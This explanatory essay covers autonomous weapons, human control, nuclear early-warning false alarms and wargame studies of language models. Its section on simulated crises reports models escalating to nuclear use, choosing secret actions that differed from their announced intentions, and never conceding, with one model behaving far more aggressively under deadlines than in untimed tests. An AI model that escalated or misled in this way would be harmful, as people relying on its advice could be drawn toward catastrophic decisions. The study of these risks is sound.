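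According to a summary in Nordic Defence Sector, FOI researchers studying the drone war expected both sides to use drones with autonomous targeting on a larger scale from autumn 2025, while officials said people would still decide on the effects. FOI also found that new designs reach the front within weeks. That leaves little time for the long testing that Hagström describes as normal for weapons, so verification was evidently not the barrier there that he took it to be. One likely reason is that when a drone fails, its owner usually loses only the drone, whereas a Patriot failure can kill the owner's pilots.

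The war has also eased the shortage of data. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine retrains publicly available AI models on its own recordings from the front. Hagström's point that real measurements are hard to make applies to countries at peace, since a country at war collects them every day. Ukraine's recordings come from one war, though, and may be of little help against another enemy or in another landscape.

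The figures for how well the drones work are much less certain. The same article covered a think-tank study by Kateryna Bondar, who found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If autonomy raises the rate to 70–80%, it makes success 3.5 to 8 times as likely from Bondar's starting point, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely from the official's.

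None of these accounts gives the total number of attacks or a record of the failures. Units may report hits more readily than misses, and pilots may use the tracker mainly when the target is easy to see. A hit rate also doesn't show what happened to the other drones. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and 750 hit the chosen targets. The success rate is 75% whether the other 250 all fell into fields or ten of them locked on to ambulances. To judge whether the weapons are reliable enough to be lawful, an outsider would need to know how many drones were launched, in what conditions, and what the failed ones struck. Ukraine has good reason to keep this information secret, since Russia could use it to defeat the drones. More is known about the Patriot accidents largely because the victims belonged to the coalition, which investigated them.

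### The commander's responsibility

In his 2016 essay for Swedish readers, Hagström argues that if an automated weapon has an effect nobody intended, the blame falls on the commander who used it rather than on a programmer. Hundreds or thousands of people write the code of a fully automated weapon over many years, so nobody can single out one of them afterwards as its maker. The military therefore has to agree in advance how the weapon should behave and in which situations a commander may use it. The commander then assesses the risks and consequences of each use. The more complex a system is, the more its users have to understand to foresee what it will do.

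This makes clear who is responsible, but it depends on the commander having been given the means to understand the weapon. Before 2003, the US Army had reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Punishing the officer on duty would not have improved the training, so responsibility before the event has to extend to those who decide how much training crews get and when a weapon is ready for use. Hagström's demand for prior agreement is in line with this, though he does not say who should answer for a poor agreement. Frequent software updates make the agreement harder to keep, because a commander who understood one version may not understand the next.

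Eklund tried to establish what human control consists of in FOI-R--4928 (2020), a master's thesis written at FOI that Hagström co-supervised. She compared definitions from states and campaign groups and found these recurring elements:

- control over the context of use
- understanding of the weapon
- understanding of the environment
- predictability and reliability
- human supervision and the ability to intervene
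- accountability
- ethical considerations

Human rights law may apply when force is used outside the fighting between armed forces. It adds requirements, including national regulations, assessments of whether force is necessary and proportionate, and the ability to tell which body of law applies.

The list is useful for finding what went wrong in a particular case. In the second Patriot accident, people were supervising and could intervene, but the officer giving the order did not know, or had forgotten, what the weapon would do in response. The list is less useful as a legal test. For example, states disagreed about whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack. Ordinary artillery would fail that requirement, since nobody can call back a shell. Eklund concluded that the concept was still too undefined to base any regulation on.

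### Whether approving a proposal is control

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by SIPRI in June 2025, examines whether keeping a person between the software and the weapon avoids these problems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system can still cause harm, but only if a person believes it and acts on it.

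But people tend to trust a machine's output more than their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and armed forces buy these systems partly to make decisions faster. SIPRI warns that an operator may end up passively approving whatever the system recommends, which would in effect make the system an autonomous weapon. Its example is Habsora, which Israel has reportedly used to recommend targets in Gaza. People formally authorise each strike, but the system is reportedly set up to produce recommendations quickly, with little to slow the step from recommendation to attack.

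The Tornado's loss may have been a failure of this kind. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the Patriot crew was acting on the computer's recommendation when it fired. A person who approves a proposal has control only if they can realistically refuse it, which requires time, some information from outside the system, and superiors who accept a refusal.

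An armed force could measure whether its officers have that kind of control. If a system's proposals are right 95 times out of 100, an officer who checks each one properly and an officer who approves everything will make different decisions in only five cases. Trainers could therefore insert proposals they know to be false and count how many each officer rejects. The US Army has moved in this direction. Hawley reports that Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But crews still make similar mistakes in tests when events depart from the script.

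### Rules for unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In May 2021, it recommended that states prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on those that target people, and for limits on all others.

Hagström argued at a 2016 ICRC meeting that it was hard to imagine a technical line between acceptable automation and unacceptable autonomy. He suggested instead requirements on reliability, development procedures, doctrine and training that would apply whatever technology a weapon used. This is a good objection to a ban on "autonomy" or "machine learning" as such, which would either cover homing missiles or depend on a definition that engineers could work around. It has less force against the ICRC's proposal, which would prohibit weapons according to how well users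 can predict their effects, because Hagström himself says that a commander must be able to foresee how a weapon will behave. How much predictability is enough and who decides remain in dispute.

For now, each state decides for itself whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Ahlström expects these reviews to become more complex, because they will have to cover an army's organisation and methods as well as the weapon. A participant in the 2016 meeting objected that states carry out the reviews alone, with little transparency, and can interpret the law differently. SIPRI adds that it is unclear how far decision-support software needs such a review.

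States have discussed new international rules in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The latest talks ended on 21 November 2026 with only a pledge to hold further discussions, meant to develop new rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement left the question open. A diplomat from a country in favour of new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

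## What false alarms and simulated crises show about stability

Boulanin and other contributors to the SIPRI volume, not Hagström, connected machine learning with nuclear crises. They are concerned about crisis stability, a situation in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to strike first. AI could undermine it if a warning system gave a false alarm of an attack, or if one state believed that another state's software could find and destroy its missiles.

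### Rare attacks and scarce data

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missiles soon after launch. Boulanin thinks machine learning could help by finding connections in large sets of intelligence data, forecasting an adversary's nuclear preparations, and enabling drones to recognise unusual troop movements. Commanders might then learn sooner and more reliably whether an attack is under way. He expects less change in nuclear command and control, which is already highly automated and which he considers too safety-critical for algorithms that engineers and operators cannot fully understand. Ordinary rule-based programs could automate it further, but nuclear-armed states seem to agree that they should not do this.

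Hagström's argument about scarce data can be extended, by inference, to warning systems. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, and there have been few serious crises between nuclear powers. Developers would have to train a system on test launches, space launches and simulations. The system could learn from these what a rocket's exhaust looks like, but it would have no real example of an attack or of the jamming, decoys and confusion that might come with one. A real attack, the most important case, might therefore lie outside its design space. Officers would have only minutes to check its output. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy puts the total time for responding to a nuclear attack at around 30 minutes, and missiles from a nearby submarine would leave less.

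Some relevant data are plentiful, however, because every quiet day provides examples of what is not an attack. Developers could use these to train an anomaly detector, which is one of the uses Hagström considers suitable for machine learning. Such a program might flag a strange reflection as readily as a missile. Testers could measure how often it raised false alarms in peacetime, but not how often it would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm during a war scare.

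Rarity causes another problem, which more training data cannot remove. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects an attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

P(attack | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. An officer then has much more reason to believe the alarm, even though the sensors are no more accurate. False alarms are therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when unusual military activity may also make them more frequent.

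### The alarm of September 1983

The best-known false alarm came at a tense point in the Cold War, when Soviet plans called for launching missiles on warning of an American attack. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring Oko, a satellite system that detected missiles by their hot exhaust plumes, when his display showed five missiles heading for the Soviet Union from the United States. The system gave the alarm its highest level of confidence, according to Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, writing in Boulanin's volume. The software had mistaken a reflection off clouds for missile plumes.

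Petrov and his team checked other intelligence but could not confirm that the alarm was false. He still reported it as false. He doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles when it could expect massive retaliation. He also knew that the system was new, and he later spoke of a gut feeling.

The volume's contributors differ over what Petrov did and how much depended on it. Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich writes that Petrov did not pass the alert up the chain of command, and that this is widely thought to have prevented a probable nuclear escalation. Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI writes that Petrov reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. Topychkanov adds that the decision to launch was not Petrov's, and that Oko was one of several sources of warning and the others did not support the alert. Other officers might therefore have caught the mistake, though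 Topychkanov still thinks the risk of a wrong order was high.

Oko ran on conventional software. Like Patriot, it shows that rules written by engineers can fail in conditions the engineers did not allow for. It can't show whether a learned system would have done better or worse. A neural network might have dismissed the cloud reflection if it had been trained on thousands of similar ones, but without them it might have made the same mistake with equal confidence. Petrov's best argument came from outside the sensor data. He asked what an attacker would hope to achieve with five missiles, and a better plume detector, whether conventional or learned, would not have answered that. His reasoning was also fallible, since it would have led him to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

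People did less well in an American case described by John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, another contributor to Boulanin's volume. On 3 June 1980, officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) telephoned the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 incoming Soviet missiles. Minutes later they called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell President Carter when a third call reported a false alarm. A computer chip costing less than a dollar had failed. Borrie suggests that the officers followed procedure mechanically even though they should arguably have seen that something was wrong.

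In November 1979, a NORAD computer showed an attack because someone had mistakenly loaded an exercise tape onto it. Operators discovered the error by checking their radars, which gave them a second, independent source of information. Learned systems could weaken this safeguard. If developers train the software for both satellites and radars on the same simulated attacks, both may misjudge the same situations, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

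### Misjudged capabilities

Software can also make a crisis more dangerous without failing. Each nuclear power wants to be sure that it could retaliate after an attack, and many rely on submarines because they are hard to find. Rickli argues in Boulanin's volume that AI could make submarines easier to track, or merely appear to. Outsiders can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot easily observe how well a program detects submarines amid the noise of the ocean. A government that overestimates a rival's program may decide it has to use its missiles early or lose them. Horowitz fears that it might then adopt a policy of launching on warning, give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, or even strike first.

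The US prototype Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that could track submarines, might cause such fears, for example. Some experts believe that large numbers of autonomous vessels would make submarines too vulnerable to rely on. Others reply that few of the vessels' sensors can detect a deeply submerged submarine, and that submarines patrol vast areas. Boulanin thought in 2019 that a revolution in submarine detection would require major advances in power, communications and sensors. But a government that fears for its submarines may act before it has proof that they are vulnerable.

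The volume's contributors don't give a case in which AI had this effect, but Borrie describes a close precedent. In the early 1980s, President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could then destroy their command in a first strike and shoot down the few missiles that survived to retaliate. They responded with Dead Hand, a partly automated retaliation system that entered service in 1985, although the American defence had not been built. They apparently thought it would increase stability, because leaders sure of retaliation would not have to launch in haste. But they kept it secret from the United States, so it could not make American leaders more cautious.

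This argument depends little on Hagström's, since it applies even if learned systems work perfectly. But the difficulty of verification he describes makes the problem worse, because a rival can hardly judge a system whose own developers are unsure what it can do. Rickli wants nuclear powers to communicate clearly about their AI capabilities, but a strong state may want to hide them and a weak one to exaggerate them. Sauer suggests that states promise not to use nuclear weapons first and keep fewer of them ready for immediate launch. Lower readiness seems more useful, because it gives people time to check a warning however good the software is.

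Borrie himself points out that faster and more reliable systems could reduce the risk of nuclear use by helping people make better-informed decisions in a crisis. For example, Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, says machine learning could reduce false alarms by helping warning radars tell missiles from aircraft and birds. Better information might also reassure a government that its retaliatory force was safe.

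This is a good reason not to reject learned systems outright, but it depends on what "reliable" means. Developers can show that a program handles birds and clouds better than the old one did, but they cannot show from real cases that it would also recognise an attack. A filter that dismisses too much could hide one. It would be prudent to add such a program to existing independent sensors rather than take the greater risk of replacing them.

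### Language models in simulated crises

A decision-support system could give dangerous advice even when its information is correct. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the judgement of three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once.

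Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

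The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation. Signalling covers nuclear alerts and posturing, tactical use means limited nuclear strikes, and a strategic threat means threatening much larger ones.

| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
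| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games. This figure is easy to misread as the share of games in which they fired nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme options. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

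GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Opponents that predicted it would remain restrained sometimes lost as a result. Tests without a deadline would have made the model look much safer than it was with a deadline, which matters to anyone buying decision-support software. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the difference.

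The exact rates deserve little weight. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the gap between 86% and 64% is three plays. The rules also produced a winner every time, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. No people took part, so the tournament cannot show whether they would have been more restrained under the same rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the games were in English, and asks whether models would show more restraint in other languages.

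The general tendency to escalate is better supported. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five older models in a different wargame and found some form of escalation in all of them. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

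These simulations test strategic judgement, not sensor failure. The models worked from written descriptions rather than readings from a faulty satellite, so their results don't show whether a learned system would have recognised the clouds in 1983. The accident rule comes closest to a false alarm, because the opponent could see an aggressive act but could not tell that it was unintended.

### Commitments on nuclear launch

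The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear launch. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These political commitments are not a binding agreement among all nuclear powers. Russia's position is harder to judge. According to Topychkanov, a Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimetr, the command system associated with Dead Hand, was operational again. He writes that it can operate fully automatically, but that authorised people can cancel the process at any stage.

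The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026, at a conference on the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reports that the treaty's 75 member countries called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned against the risks of AI in command systems. All nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the conference.

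Even if every nuclear power promised that a person would make the final decision, the promise would not protect that person from a false warning. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm in 1983 and ordered a launch, people would still have made the decision. To address this danger, a commitment would also have to cover the warning system, including independent sensors and enough time to question their readings.
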